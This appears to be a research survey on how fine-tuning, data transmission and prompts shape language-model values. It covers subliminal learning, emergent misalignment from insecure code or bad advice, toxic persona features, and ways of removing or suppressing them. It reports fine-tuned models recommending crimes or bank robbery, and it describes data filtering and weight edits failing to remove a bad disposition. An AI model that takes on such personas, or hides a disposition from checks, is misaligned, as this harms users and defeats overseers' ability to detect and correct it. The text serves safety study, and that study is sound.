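Cloud and colleagues reported a similar effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. As *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes it, a researcher might use a system prompt to make a teacher model favour cats, then train a student model on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student may then favour cats without that prompt, because a preference that came from the teacher's context is now in the student's weights.

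The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model. In experiments on base models, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that a preference could also pass between teachers and students that differed in starting weights, pretraining data, size or architecture, although early failures between unrelated models had suggested that shared starting weights were necessary. The results of Liu and colleagues fit this finding, since the largest average shift on the covered questions was in OLMo, a student from a different model family than the teachers.

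Removing unwanted examples from the training data may therefore not remove a trait. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that filtering SFT data often works surprisingly poorly, and considers seven possible reasons. Subliminal learning would cause such failures, because a filter that screens for examples of a trait would not reject a correct arithmetic answer that transmits it.

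## Why can a narrow lesson change a model's values in general?

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can change its answers on subjects that the training data doesn't cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. When asked about unrelated matters, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Examples placed in a prompt can have a similar effect without training.

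*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a control experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model on insecure code presented as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, even though the code was nearly identical to that in the original experiment. The difference therefore seems to lie in what the exchange implied about the assistant's intentions.

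In the usual test, the fine-tuned model answers open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. The rate depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found 20 per cent misaligned answers on eight questions they selected, but 6 per cent on 48 questions they fixed in advance.

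Training data other than insecure code can also make a model broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and personal finance, and each dataset had this effect. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. A version of GPT-4o without safety training also became misaligned.

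The effect of insecure code is much less reliable in other models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure and on secure code, twice each. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were significantly more misaligned after insecure code than after secure code in both runs. Reckless medical advice misaligned all 12. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that larger models are more susceptible, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports no clear relationship with size across eight open-weight models and thirteen datasets. Many experiments on the causes of this misalignment use bad advice because it has a strong effect even in models small enough to study closely.

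### Two explanations

Training can change a behaviour without aiming at it. Let $L$ be the loss on the narrow data, and let $M$ measure how strongly the model prefers a harmful answer to some unrelated question. A small training step of size $\eta$ changes $M$ by approximately

$$\Delta M \approx -\eta\, \nabla M \cdot \nabla L$$

so $M$ changes whenever the two gradients are not at right angles. Researchers disagree about why the gradients should line up in this case.

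Nadaf calls the two explanations inference and accumulation. According to the inference explanation, the network learns during pretraining to represent what kind of author is writing, because an author's traits tend to go together across subjects, and it uses this representation on every topic. Skilfully bad answers are evidence of a bad author, so training on them changes the representation and therefore the network's answers on every subject.

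A calculation shows why the security course would matter. Suppose the odds are 1 to 99 that the assistant is malicious, and that a malicious author is ten times as likely as a careful one to leave a security hole unmentioned. Each example multiplies the odds by ten, so after three examples they are about 10 to 1 that the assistant is malicious. If the user has asked for insecure code for teaching, both kinds of author would supply it, so the odds don't change. Gradient descent doesn't carry out this calculation, but according to the inference explanation, it has much the same result.

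On the accumulation explanation, training changes whichever weights reduce the loss, and some of those weights also affect unrelated behaviour. The model draws no conclusion about an author. Because so many neurons contribute to several values at once, some side effects seem unavoidable. It is less obvious why they should take the form of recommending crimes, or why a different reason for writing the same code should prevent them.

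In both explanations, gradients cause the change in values. The explanations differ on whether the gradients do this by changing a representation of character that the model already had. If so, researchers should be able to find that representation in a model not fine-tuned on bad data, and blocking it should prevent the misalignment.

### Persona features

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They had trained the autoencoder on the middle layer's activations for pretraining text. They ran both versions of the model on 44 test prompts, ranked the features by how much their activation had risen, and steered the original model with the top 1,000. They then studied the ten features with the strongest effect on misalignment.

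The strongest of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona feature, was active on speech by morally questionable characters in pretraining text and on jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model give misaligned answers in the voice of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the activations of misaligned versions suppressed the misalignment. The change in this feature's activation also separated every misaligned model in the study's main comparison from every aligned one. Several of the other nine features represented sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

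One explanation is that a model learns many characters during pretraining, some of them bad. Strengthening a bad character reduces the loss by making the wrong answers in the training data more likely, but it also makes the character's other behaviour more likely. The persona selection model extends this idea to assistants in general.

Reinforcement learning experiments provide some support for this explanation. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for wrong answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer, so they suggest that training may activate a representation the model already has. Some of these models mentioned playing a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT" in their written reasoning.

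The features have different effects and do not amount to one evil character. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. Different training sets also activated different combinations of features. Wang and colleagues say they have only a limited understanding of how the features produce particular behaviours.

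The toxic persona feature also became substantially more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, although the model still gave no misaligned answers on the main test. Misaligned answers appeared when 25 per cent of the health examples or 75 per cent of the code examples were bad. A model's activations can therefore show the beginning of a change that a behavioural test misses.

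### Directions and rank-one adapters

Two related studies from 2025 found that very small interventions could produce broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues report that Turner, Soligo and others did this with a rank-one LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix. Such an adapter changes the matrix's output only along one fixed vector, by an amount that can vary. If adding that vector makes answers worse on many subjects, the rest of the network must already use it, or something close to it, across those subjects.

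Soligo, Turner and colleagues then computed the difference in mean activations between misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction to the original model's activations made the model misaligned, and removing it from the activations of several fine-tuned models made them more aligned. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, point out that all these models came from one instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Models with the same starting weights may share a direction that other models lack.

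Drake and Eberstadt took a direction from one fine-tuned copy of Qwen2.5-32B and added it to a model that shared its pretraining but not its fine-tuning. The direction had a small effect: 2.8 per cent of the recipient's answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1 per cent when a random direction was added.

Drake and Eberstadt also found less overlap between training sets than a simple comparison suggests. The directions for bad financial advice and extreme-sports advice had a cosine of 0.57, but it fell to 0.04 after they corrected for activations varying more along some directions than others. The highest corrected cosine for any pair was 0.27, between insecure code and medical advice. They therefore describe the persona as a partly shared subspace, meaning several directions, only some of which the training sets share.

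Turner and colleagues also reported a sudden turn in the adapter's vectors during training. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with alternating phases of bad and good financial advice. They saw a turn in the first phase but not in the later ones, even though the model's behaviour changed then too. A turn in the vectors is therefore not a reliable sign that a model has become misaligned.

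### Tracing the features to web text

If these characters come from pretraining, some kinds of pretraining text should activate them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for such text using four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, then searched for features using Wang and colleagues' method. One feature in Gemma 3 27B is active on requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant. Steering the aligned model with this feature made 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, while fine-tuning never made more than 35 per cent misaligned.

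Steering with an arbitrary feature rarely produces misaligned answers. In the three smaller models, features chosen for their meaning produced 2 to 5 per cent misaligned answers on average at the best steering strength. Features picked at random from those that fine-tuning had amplified most produced 0.2 per cent or less. But only a fifth of the chosen features caused any misalignment, so a plausible label did not reliably predict that a feature would cause it.

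Vetter and colleagues then ranked one million web documents by how strongly they activated each of 23 causal features. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic writing on many topics. The documents came from an open collection, because the models' own training data is not public. A document that strongly activates a feature may not be the kind the model learned that feature from.

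Next, they fine-tuned three of the models on the documents, lightly cleaned and paired with suitable user prompts. At most 4.6 per cent of answers were misaligned, and in that case about a third were incoherent. They then used GPT-4o-mini to write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. After fine-tuning on these, Gemma 3 gave 10.4 per cent misaligned answers, with under 10 per cent incoherent. Questions and answers inspired by random documents led to only 4.0 per cent misaligned answers, so the content of the original documents contributed to the effect.

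Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant's role. This would fit the inference explanation, because a cruel reply from the assistant is evidence about the assistant, whereas a story about a villain is evidence about the villain. Their experiment can't confirm it, though, because the new examples were written as replies and also had their words chosen by a language model, and the documents differed from them in both respects.

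### A persona subspace in the untouched model

Wang, Vetter and their colleagues selected their features by comparing models before and after fine-tuning. Nadaf extracted a set of directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before fine-tuning it. The model wrote a response under a neutral system prompt. Nadaf then fed the response back to the model twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as careful. The response was identical both times, so any difference in the activations came from the description of the speaker.

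Nadaf averaged these differences over the words of each response and used a singular value decomposition to find the four directions that best summarised them. Repeating this for four subjects, including code and medicine, gave four subspaces, each with four dimensions out of the residual stream's 5,120. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two subspaces of dimension $k$, their overlap is

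$$\frac{1}{k}\lVert U^\top V\rVert_F^2$$

which is the sum of all the squared cosines between the two sets of vectors, divided by $k$. It is 1 for identical subspaces and about $4/5120$, or 0.0008, for random ones. The average overlap between subjects was 0.51. The model therefore represents a reckless speaker in a similar way whether the subject is code or medicine.

Most of the shared persona subspace represents something other than writing style, since it overlapped the shared style subspace by only 0.18. Nadaf built the style subspaces from contrasts in style, and they overlapped across subjects even more than the persona subspaces did, at 0.80.

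#### The first training step

Nadaf next tested whether fine-tuning begins to change the model's general behaviour at once. The measure was a log-probability margin, which is the average log-probability of harmful answers to unrelated questions minus that of harmless ones. With the Adam optimiser, the first training step moves every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Its effect on the margin is therefore proportional to

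$$R = \nabla M \cdot \big(-\operatorname{sign}(\nabla L)\big)$$

Insecure code raised the margin more than the same code with the teaching explanation in 69 per cent of the 75 prompt groups, but the difference was only about 7 per cent of the effect the two versions shared. Relative to the size of the gradients, a step on ordinary chat data raised the margin more than a step on insecure code did. Most of the initial push towards harmful answers therefore has nothing to do with bad intent, and Nadaf accepts that accumulation explains this part.

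The effect of intent did not appear in the model's answers. After training, the judge classed 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of answers as misaligned in models trained on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent in models trained on the teaching version. This is, if anything, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found. The contrast between the two versions is the main observation the inference explanation is meant to account for, and this model reproduces it only in its gradients.

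*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence of a link that exists before training. It found that a model's activations on a test question, recorded before fine-tuning, could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards.

#### Removal and injection

For the main experiment, Nadaf trained the model on bad advice while removing the persona subspace from the residual stream at every step:

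$$x \leftarrow x - UU^\top x$$

This intervention reduced the fine-tuned model's rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to 0.0 per cent across all 83 groups of test questions. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the rate at 27.5 per cent. The persona subspace partly overlapped a direction associated with the model's usual assistant character, but leaving that direction in place did not change the result.

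The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score for this narrow behaviour fell from 0.90 to zero. This score came from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so the two measurements are not independent. Even so, a model that never learned the narrow lesson would have nothing to generalise. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the ability to portray any bad character, rather than something specific to misalignment. The random subspace was also a weak control in one respect, because Nadaf did not match the two subspaces for how much of the model's normal activity they carried.

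Nadaf then added the persona directions to the original model, which had never been trained on bad advice. As the dose increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 per cent, with at least 98 per cent of answers coherent. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The original model therefore contains a representation that can make it behave badly, but fine-tuning may not use the same one. We could expect directions built from the description of a reckless speaker to produce reckless answers either way.

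Nadaf tested that connection more directly in a smaller experiment, removing the subspace from an already misaligned model only while it answered questions. Misaligned answers fell by 36 per cent (confidence interval 17 to 52 per cent). The subspace therefore carries part of the misalignment that fine-tuning produced, but the rest either works through other parts of the model or survives this kind of removal.

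Removing a direction during training differs from steering away from it. Drake and Eberstadt steered away from a persona direction by subtracting it while they trained all the weights of two Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 24 to 50 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 19 to 28 per cent in the 32-billion-parameter one. They suggest that training compensated for the subtraction by pushing the model further along the direction. Training can't compensate this way if the intervention removes everything along the direction, no matter how much the network adds there.

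### Reading a disposition and finding its weights

Since removing the subspace from the activations prevented misalignment, one might expect the same result from forbidding weight changes that write into it. Nadaf tested this by projecting the subspace out of the weight gradient:

$$\Delta W \leftarrow (I - UU^\top)\,\Delta W$$

With the restriction, the model gave 26.6 per cent misaligned answers, against 26.7 per cent without it, and learned the narrow behaviour nearly as well. Both runs trained only the two kinds of matrix that write to the residual stream, while the earlier experiment trained seven kinds, so the comparison between activations and weights is not exact.

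A small example shows how the restriction can fail. Suppose the stream holds three numbers and the third is the persona reading. Fine-tuning cannot change what is written to the third number directly, so it trains the model to add 1 to the second. A later neuron, unchanged by fine-tuning, already copies the second number to the third. The persona reading therefore rises by 1, even though none of the changed weights write to it directly. Deleting the third number from the activations would have prevented this, whatever route the signal took.

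Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the disposition out of the weights after training. One tried to separate the general disposition from the ability to portray a bad author on request, but it reduced that ability at least as much as it reduced misalignment. Another subtracted the persona component, which was only 0.3 per cent of the total weight change from fine-tuning, and this did not reduce misalignment.

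The last edit changed the weights so that the writing matrices could no longer write into the persona subspace. Nadaf used it to test whether an edit removes a disposition or only suppresses it. The test adds increasing doses of the persona direction and records the dose at which the model starts to prefer harmful answers. If an edit has removed the disposition, the model should need a larger dose than before and respond less to each further increase. The edited model started to prefer harmful answers at the same dose as the unedited one, 0.15, and its preference rose about 1.2 times as steeply with dose. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again, about 97 per cent of them lay inside the subspace the edit had supposedly cleared. A prompt modelled on inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for bad behaviour during training, also brought back the preference.

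A direction in the activations that shows a disposition may therefore be a poor guide to which weights produce it. Persona vectors and probes can still be useful for monitoring, because all the routes to the behaviour may pass through the activations they measure. But deleting the corresponding part of the weights can leave the model with other routes to the behaviour. This goes further than Hase and colleagues' finding that edits to facts succeeded almost anywhere, because here an edit failed in what looked like the obvious place.

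It may still be possible to edit out the disposition, despite these failures. All three edits used the same simple method of translating activation directions into weight directions, and they were tested by measuring log-probabilities rather than by judging the model's answers. Nadaf found another set of directions in the weights of published misaligned models, and the changes from fine-tuning were far more concentrated along these. Preventing updates along these directions during training lowered the margin for harmful answers by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for random directions, though the statistical evidence was borderline. It also greatly weakened the model's ability to play a bad character on request. Nobody has tried editing these directions after training.

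Drake and Eberstadt reached a somewhat different result in a larger model. In Qwen2.5-32B, a LoRA update trained on insecure code was 3.7 times as concentrated along their persona direction as expected by chance, compared with 1.7 times for secure code. Because the residual stream has thousands of dimensions, even 3.7 times chance is well under 1 per cent of the update. The pattern disappeared when they used a persona vector extracted from the instruction-tuned model before any fine-tuning on insecure code.

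Further training can change a model's answers more easily than editing can. After Wang and colleagues trained the GPT-4o model that insecure code had misaligned on 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. They did not test whether the disposition was gone or only suppressed. Rao and colleagues warn that such recoveries can be misleading. Training on 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to realign a model and protect it against more bad advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

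### What makes the change broad or narrow?

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that, on average, the models had learned 93 per cent of the insecure-code task before their answers to other questions became detectably worse. This fits the accumulation explanation, which holds that continuing to train a model after it has learned the task changes its other behaviour. But with medical advice, misalignment appeared after only 39 per cent of the training progress, and avoiding it meant giving up much of the task. Late misalignment also doesn't rule out an early change of character, because a shift in log-probabilities can begin with the first training step, as in Nadaf's measurements, and take much longer to show up in the model's answers.

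How freely training can change the weights also affects how far a narrow lesson spreads. Drake and Eberstadt found that a rank-32 LoRA update on insecure code made 3.4 per cent of Qwen2.5-32B's answers misaligned, while training all the weights on the same data made 0.3 per cent misaligned. Among LoRA updates, the rate was 10.4 per cent at rank one and 1.3 per cent at rank 64. They suggest that a small update cannot build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so it uses the existing bad persona as a shortcut, whereas full training can build that mechanism and leave the persona alone.

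On this account, both the data and the training method determine whether a lesson spreads. Bad medical advice is closer to general bad behaviour than insecure code is, and it misaligned the model at rates of 25 per cent with LoRA and 22 per cent with full training. The evidence for the shortcut is limited. The LoRA result did not appear in one of five training runs, and models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed no effect of rank. Lower-rank updates had also learned less of the task, so rank may not be the only cause.

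Ordinary training settings seem to offer little control over how far bad advice spreads. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models in many different ways and compared the rate of bad behaviour on the training subject, $p_{\text{in}}$, with the rate on another subject, $p_{\text{out}}$. The two followed approximately

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

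where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. For each pair of subjects, much the same line fitted all five models. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the rank of the update mostly moved a model along the line, so it reduced bad behaviour elsewhere mainly by reducing how much of the lesson the model learned.

The slope of the line did depend on which layers were trained. After training on medical advice, the slope for do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when only the first three layers were updated and 0.37 when only the last three were. Suppose that, in both cases, 16 per cent of do-it-yourself advice is unsafe when half of the medical advice is. If training raises the medical figure to 84 per cent, the do-it-yourself figure rises to 36 per cent with early layers and 26 per cent with late ones. A change in the early layers can affect everything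 the later layers compute, which may be why it spreads further. Sycophancy spread almost completely to other subjects whichever layers were trained, so the depth of an update does not limit the spread of every trait.

Nadaf also tested whether variety in the bad data matters. If the model is inferring a character, a fixed amount of bad advice should be more convincing when it covers several subjects. Training on bad data spread over four subjects raised the log-probability of harmful answers by 128 nats (units of natural logarithm). Adding the weight changes from four single-subject models raised it by 116, and training on harmless data about four subjects raised it by 115. The extra 12 or 13 nats support the inference explanation but are only about a tenth of the total. On the full margin, which also accounts for harmless answers, training on the mixed bad data did worse than adding the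 weight changes, and the difference in judged answers was too uncertain to settle the question.

Stronger evidence for a shared character comes from varying the system prompt used in training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models on four behaviours, including sycophancy and mentioning goblins, each under one of 15 system prompts, and measured how much the behaviour weakened under other prompts. It weakened less when the training prompt produced activations close to those of the model's default character. The correlation between distance from the default and the amount of weakening was 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

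Similar prompts might simply share habits of wording, so Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance directly. They first used unrelated web text to train a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would by default, and then taught it sycophancy under that prompt. Sycophancy was still weaker under other prompts, but the gap shrank from 26 percentage points to about 6. For mentioning goblins, the gap shrank only from 62 to 51 points, so even a lesson learned close to the default character can stay largely tied to its prompt.

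## How can a prompt change behaviour when no weight changes?

A developer who wants a model to give cautious financial advice can fine-tune it on cautious answers or write "recommend only low-risk investments" in the system prompt. Both methods may produce much the same advice, but only fine-tuning changes the weights.

Attention copies information from the instruction into the residual stream at later tokens, so the same MLP weights receive a different input, as in the earlier example of the insulting poem.

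The effect on a single head is easy to write down. Suppose that at some later token the head gives a share $p$ of its attention to the instruction. Its output is then

$$o' = (1-p)\,o + p\,c$$

where $o$ is its output from the rest of the text alone and $c$ is a weighted average of the vectors it copies from the instruction. An instruction that takes 30 per cent of the attention reduces the contribution of everything else to 70 per cent and adds a new vector. Both $p$ and $c$ depend on the current token's query, so one instruction has different effects at different tokens. In deeper layers $o$ changes too, because the tokens in between have already taken in information from the instruction.

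*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) describes the same two effects for trained prefixes, vectors that a developer optimises and places before the text. In its experiments, longer prefixes changed the attention pattern more.

### A prompt as a patch to the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that changing the MLP's input in this way is equivalent to changing its weights. Let $a$ be the attention output at the current token without the context, $a_C$ the output with it, and $W$ the first weight matrix of the MLP, whose rows are the neurons' read vectors. The block gives the same output without the context as with it if we replace $W$ by $W + \Delta W$, where

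$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

This patch has rank one, like the smallest LoRA updates and the edits that ROME makes to facts. The proof takes three lines and requires only that $a$ is not zero:

$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta W\,a &= W(a_C - a)\,\frac{a^\top a}{\lVert a\rVert^2} = W(a_C - a)\\
(W + \Delta W)\,a &= Wa + W(a_C - a)\\
&= W a_C
\end{aligned}$$

The rest of the MLP receives the same numbers either way, so it produces the same output.

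For example, let $W$ have rows $(2,1)$ and $(0,3)$, and suppose that attention produces $(1,0)$ without the context and $(1,1)$ with it. The original matrix turns $(1,0)$ into $(2,0)$ and $(1,1)$ into $(3,3)$. The two attention outputs differ by $(0,1)$, which $W$ turns into $(1,3)$, so the patch and the patched matrix are

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\3&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W+\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\3&3\end{pmatrix}$$

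The patched matrix turns $(1,0)$ into $(3,3)$, which is what the original matrix computed with the context.

The patch has no effect on inputs at right angles to $a$. For example, both matrices turn $(0,1)$ into $(1,3)$, because the patch changes the output in proportion to the input's dot product with $(1,0)$, which is zero here.

Other patches also turn $(1,0)$ into $(3,3)$. One has rows $(1,1)$ and $(3,3)$, but it changes the result for $(0,1)$ from $(1,3)$ to $(2,6)$. The formula gives the patch with the smallest sum of squared entries, which is 10 here, compared with 20 for the alternative.

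The theorem also applies to part of a context. To isolate the effect of a system prompt, we let $a$ be the attention output when the model processes the conversation alone, and $a_C$ the output when it processes the system prompt and the conversation together.

### What the equivalence leaves unexplained

A prompt does not train the model. The model never computes the patch, and we can work it out only after running the model with the context, because the formula contains $a_C$. Dherin and colleagues therefore call the patch implicit. It also disappears with the context, so a new conversation without the instruction starts from the original behaviour, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps what it has learned.

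The theorem holds for any prompt and any weights, so even a string of random characters has a patch in an untrained network. The existence of a patch therefore can't explain why an instruction such as "never excuse dishonesty" makes a trained assistant more honest. The explanation must come from what that particular patch does, which depends on what information the trained attention heads copy and how the trained neurons respond to it.

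Dherin and colleagues also show that, as a model reads a prompt token by token, the successive patches can be written as steps of gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks. They acknowledge that this is partly algebra, since any series of additive changes can be written that way. Their experiments are more informative. In a transformer trained to predict the outputs of linear functions from examples, the implicit patches reduced the error about as well as fine-tuning on the same examples, and both changed the weights in similar directions. But a prompt that asks a model to act on a value may contain no examples, and this experiment gives no reason to expect its patch to resemble the result of training.

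### From a simplified block to a language model

The proof above leaves out the skip connection, the path by which the residual stream bypasses the MLP. Patching $W$ corrects only what the MLP computes. The stream still lacks $a_C - a$, so a second patch has to add this vector, $(0,1)$ in the example, to the block's output. Steering also adds a vector to the stream, so we can describe a prompt's effect on a block as a weight edit combined with a steering vector.

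In December 2025, Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the proof to every token position and every block, with the skip connections and normalisation steps that transformers normally use. If $f$ and $g$ are the MLP's full inputs without and with the context, the weight patch is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(g-f)\,f^\top}{\lVert f\rVert^2}$$

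With a skip connection, the weight update still has rank one, and a change to the output bias accounts for what the skip connection carries. The experiments tested the result on small transformers that learn linear functions, not on language models.

Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, did test language models. Models such as Llama and Gemma have no output bias to change, so Goldwaser and colleagues put the second patch into other weights. In Llama's design, it becomes a rank-one change to the MLP's output matrix, and in Gemma's, it changes a vector that rescales the output. They patch a whole model one layer at a time, from the first layer up. Each patched layer gives the output that the prompt would have produced, so the next layer starts from the right vector.

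Goldwaser and colleagues asked Gemma 3 1B for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from the perspective of a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the request and the words already written, and computed a new set of weight patches before each token. At 32-bit precision, the patched model chose the same tokens as the original model with the prompt. At a commonly used 16-bit precision, it chose the same token 87.5 per cent of the time, and a numerically more stable patch raised this to 100 per cent. Weight changes can therefore reproduce a persona's tone as well as the subject of a request. The researchers caution that the model doesn't necessarily make such changes itself when it processes a prompt.

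### Replacing a prompt with a fixed change

These patches differ from one token to the next, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for every token. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, tested how well a single fixed patch can stand in for a prompt. They ran a model on sample texts with and without an instruction and averaged the differences in attention output:

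$$\bar\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_{C,i} - a_i)$$

They call this difference in means a thought vector, and they fit a matching change to the weight matrix by least squares. A persona vector is computed in much the same way. Among all fixed vectors, the thought vector has the smallest total squared distance from the vectors required for the individual tokens. This gives a theoretical reason for using a difference in means, which researchers had adopted because it worked.

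Fixed patches replaced some instructions better than others in Gemma 3 1B. With ten examples, the patch and the instruction both reached 100 per cent accuracy at multiplying numbers. Accuracy at translating French words into English was 92.7 per cent with the patch and 97.4 per cent with the instruction, while accuracy at naming a country's capital was 47.6 per cent with the patch and 79.0 per cent with the instruction. The closest task to a value was rewriting toxic comments politely. The patch reduced toxicity from 90.5 to 6.2 per cent, about as much as the instruction did, but its rewrites were less similar in meaning to human-written versions.

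A fixed patch can't always reproduce an instruction's effect at every token. Suppose attention produces $(1,0)$ at two tokens without the instruction. With the instruction, it produces $(1,1)$ at the first and $(1,2)$ at the second, which the same matrix $W$ as before turns into $(3,3)$ and $(4,6)$. The patched matrix would have to turn $(1,0)$ into both of these outputs, which no single matrix can do. The least-squares compromise, $(3.5,4.5)$, is wrong at both tokens.

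In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how much a prompt's effect varies between tokens. They had models write answers under prompts that asked for a trait such as sycophancy, fed the same answers back without those prompts, and calculated the difference in activations at each token. The prompts changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token.

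They therefore made the strength of steering depend on the current activation:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(x\cdot w + b)\,z$$

Training sets the vectors $w$ and $z$ and the number $b$ so that the steered activations approximate the prompted ones. Apart from $\alpha$, the added term has the form of a single MLP neuron, which reads along $w$ and writes along $z$. This method outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks and compared favourably with prompting on two of them. It assumes that a prompt acts along one direction, but Heyman and Vandeputte found that this doesn't hold for every instruction.

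### When steering can reproduce fine-tuning

For small changes, we can compare the effects of steering and fine-tuning term by term. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, did this for the gated MLPs in most current models. The result is easier to follow without the gate, when the MLP's output is $\sum_j \sigma(x\cdot k_j)\,v_j$. Steering that adds a small vector $\Delta x$ before the MLP changes the output by approximately

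$$\sum_j \sigma'(x\cdot k_j)\,(\Delta x\cdot k_j)\,v_j$$

and small changes to the weights change it by approximately

$$\sum_j \sigma'(x\cdot k_j)\,(x\cdot\Delta k_j)\,v_j \;+\; \sum_j \sigma(x\cdot k_j)\,\Delta v_j$$

The terms containing $\sigma'$ are equal if $\Delta x\cdot k_j = x\cdot\Delta k_j$ for every neuron. Steering then changes each neuron's activation just as new read vectors would. The remaining term, $\sum_j \sigma(x\cdot k_j)\,\Delta v_j$, comes from changes to the write vectors, and steering before the MLP produces no equivalent term. Adila and colleagues write it as $(\Delta W_d)m$, where $W_d$ is the matrix of write vectors and $m$ contains the neurons' activation strengths.

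Prompts have the same limitation inside an MLP. A prompt can make a neuron more or less active, but it can't change the neuron's output weights. Fine-tuning can change both.

Changes to the read vectors are also hard to match with a steering vector. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 3.5 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so a steering vector has too few numbers to reproduce an arbitrary change to all the neurons' activations, even a small one.

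Steering after the MLP avoids the missing-term problem because a vector added there can equal $(\Delta W_d)m$ for the current input. Steering after the whole block can also reproduce changes that come from attention. In the Llama model Adila and colleagues measured, the MLP's output was only 40 to 70 per cent as large as the block's, so steering only the MLP could miss a lot.

They then trained small adapters for models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The adapters compute a vector from the current activation and add it after every block. On six tests, mostly of reasoning and mathematics and none of values, the adapters came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average, with at most 0.04 per cent as many trained parameters. Fixed vectors, which are closer to what most studies of values use, were 1.7 to 4.7 points behind on average.

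#### What each can do alone

Neither method can reproduce everything the other does. Suppose the stream holds a single number $x$ and a block outputs $x + \text{ReLU}(x)$, where the MLP contributes $\text{ReLU}(x)$. This block turns 2 into 4 and leaves −2 unchanged. We want it to output the absolute value, so that 2 and −2 both give 2.

Fine-tuning the MLP's output weight gives $x + \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(x)$. This is −2 when $x$ is −2, whatever the value of $\alpha$, because the MLP contributes nothing to negative inputs. Steering that rescales the block's output gives $\beta\,(x + \text{ReLU}(x))$, which needs $\beta = 0.5$ for an input of 2 and $\beta = -1$ for an input of −2. Using both methods gives the right answer:

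$$-1\cdot\big(x - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x)\big) = |x|$$

Fine-tuning changed only the MLP's contribution, and steering changed the whole sum by the same factor. Together they can adjust the two parts of the sum separately. This result holds only if the neurons' read weights stay fixed, so fine-tuning every weight could do more than the example suggests.

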